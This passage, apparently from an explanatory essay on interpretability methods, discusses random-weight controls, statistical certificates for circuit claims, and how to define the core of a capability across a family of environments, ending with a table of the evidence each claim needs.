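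*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which careless statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes a control that works for many methods. The experimenter applies the method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method finds an equally good circuit there, the circuit in the trained network is not evidence of anything the model learned. The paper calls this a low bar, and it is easier to pass than a comparison with other circuits in the same trained model. But a search powerful enough to find a circuit almost anywhere could still fail it.

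He and colleagues instead require positive evidence before asserting a claim. Their certificates have a fixed chance of error α, such as 5%, whatever the true mechanism is. The number of experiments needed depends on D, the average amount of evidence that one experiment provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. On average, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least

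log(1/α) / D

experiments. If α is 0.05 and D is 0.01, this is about 300. For the claim that some set of at most k components is sufficient, D shrinks with the square of the distance between the best set's success rate and the required rate. Halving this distance therefore raises the minimum from 300 to about 1,200.

If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This can happen when the experiments measure only behaviour. He and colleagues built two networks with identical inputs and outputs, one with feedback connections and one without. Behavioural tests could never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

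They also used their method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a mechanism for refusing requests. For 89% of the claims, the number of experiments was within the range they had predicted. This is strong evidence that such claims can be tested properly. But the certificate covers only the prompts and interventions used in the experiment, so it doesn't extend to a new kind of prompt, and neither does Anani and colleagues' guarantee of stability.

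### Whether a capability can have a core

A more basic objection is that if every minimal core depends on an environment, then a capability such as arithmetic or planning has no core of its own, only a core for particular sums in a particular format or particular puzzles on a particular board.

The objection is correct about claims that mention no environment, but dependence on conditions doesn't make a quantity meaningless. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, and chemists deal with this by stating the pressure. Similarly, a researcher can state a family of environments that together represent the capability, such as sums of different lengths written in digits and in words. There are several ways to define a core over such a family:

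- The shared core contains the components that appear in the core for every environment.
- The worst-case core is the smallest set that passes in every environment separately.
- The union core contains every component that appears in the core for at least one environment.

For the memory agent, the family could consist of one environment where the goal stays visible and another where it disappears.

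| Core over both environments | Components | Goal visible | Goal hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Worst-case | A and B, or A and C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Union of all the cores | A, B and C | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The shared core shows what the environments have in common, but it may not work by itself. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the connections common to all the conditions performed poorly on their own. The union usually works, but it includes backup copies and anything else the searches happened to return, and it can fail if components from different cores interfere with each other. The worst-case core is closest to what people mean by the core of a capability, because it has to perform in every environment and has no parts that could be removed without making it fail in at least one. It may still not be unique, as with the agent.

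A critic could object that this only works for narrow families, because adding environments adds components to the core until it is most of the model again. How quickly this happens depends on whether new environments keep requiring new components. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and each environment needs the same 50 plus 20 others. The table gives the expected number of components needed if these 20 are drawn at random from all the remaining 950, or from a pool of only 100.

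| Number of environments | Extra components from all 950 | Extra components from a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 232 | 139 |
| 100 | 887 | 150 |

With a single environment, the two models look the same. After 100 environments, the core is 89% of one model but 15% of the other. An experimenter can therefore test the critic's reply by adding environments and recording whether the core stops growing. The experimenter should choose the environments before the search, because choosing them later would make it possible to keep the core small by leaving out the difficult ones.

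There is little direct evidence on what such curves look like in real language models. Li and Subramani's results suggest that their shape depends on the size of the components. Circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks share most of their members even between unrelated tasks, so a core made of these units might soon stop growing. Much of this overlap is whole feed-forward blocks, whose neurons may do different things. Circuits of neurons overlap only between closely related tasks, so a core made of neurons would probably keep growing for longer.

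Defining a core over a family of tasks therefore answers the claim that no capability can have a core, but it doesn't guarantee that the core will be small. If the core for a broad family of reasoning tasks turns out to be most of the model, that is a finding about reasoning in that model, and it would count against a compact cognitive core, at least one that ablation could extract without retraining.

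### What each claim requires

The claims in this table get broader from top to bottom. A claim about a whole capability needs its own evidence and most of the evidence listed above it.

| Claim about a set of components | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Needed here | Removing the set lowers the score in this environment by clearly more than removing random sets of the same size and type |
| Sufficient here | The set passes a keep-only test on held-out prompts, with a stated tolerance and at least two replacement values |
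| Minimal here | No smaller set inside it passes; if there are too many to test, a search that removes groups as well as single components, with the result reported as an upper bound |
| Needed more here than there | A crossed design with control ablations, and an interaction that is larger than its error and present in both accuracy and log-odds |
| Needed more because of the subject, format or difficulty | A change in that factor alone, with the others held constant |
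| Needed only for this task | No meaningful loss on a stated list of other tasks, in tests sensitive enough to detect one and with possible backups removed too |
| Specialized for this task | Evidence of what the components compute, and tests on other tasks that require the same operation |
| The mechanism for this task | Agreement between repeated searches by different methods, and interventions that rule out the other circuits that work |
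| Core of the capability | A worst-case core for a family of environments chosen in advance, which also passes in new environments from that family and stops growing as more are added |
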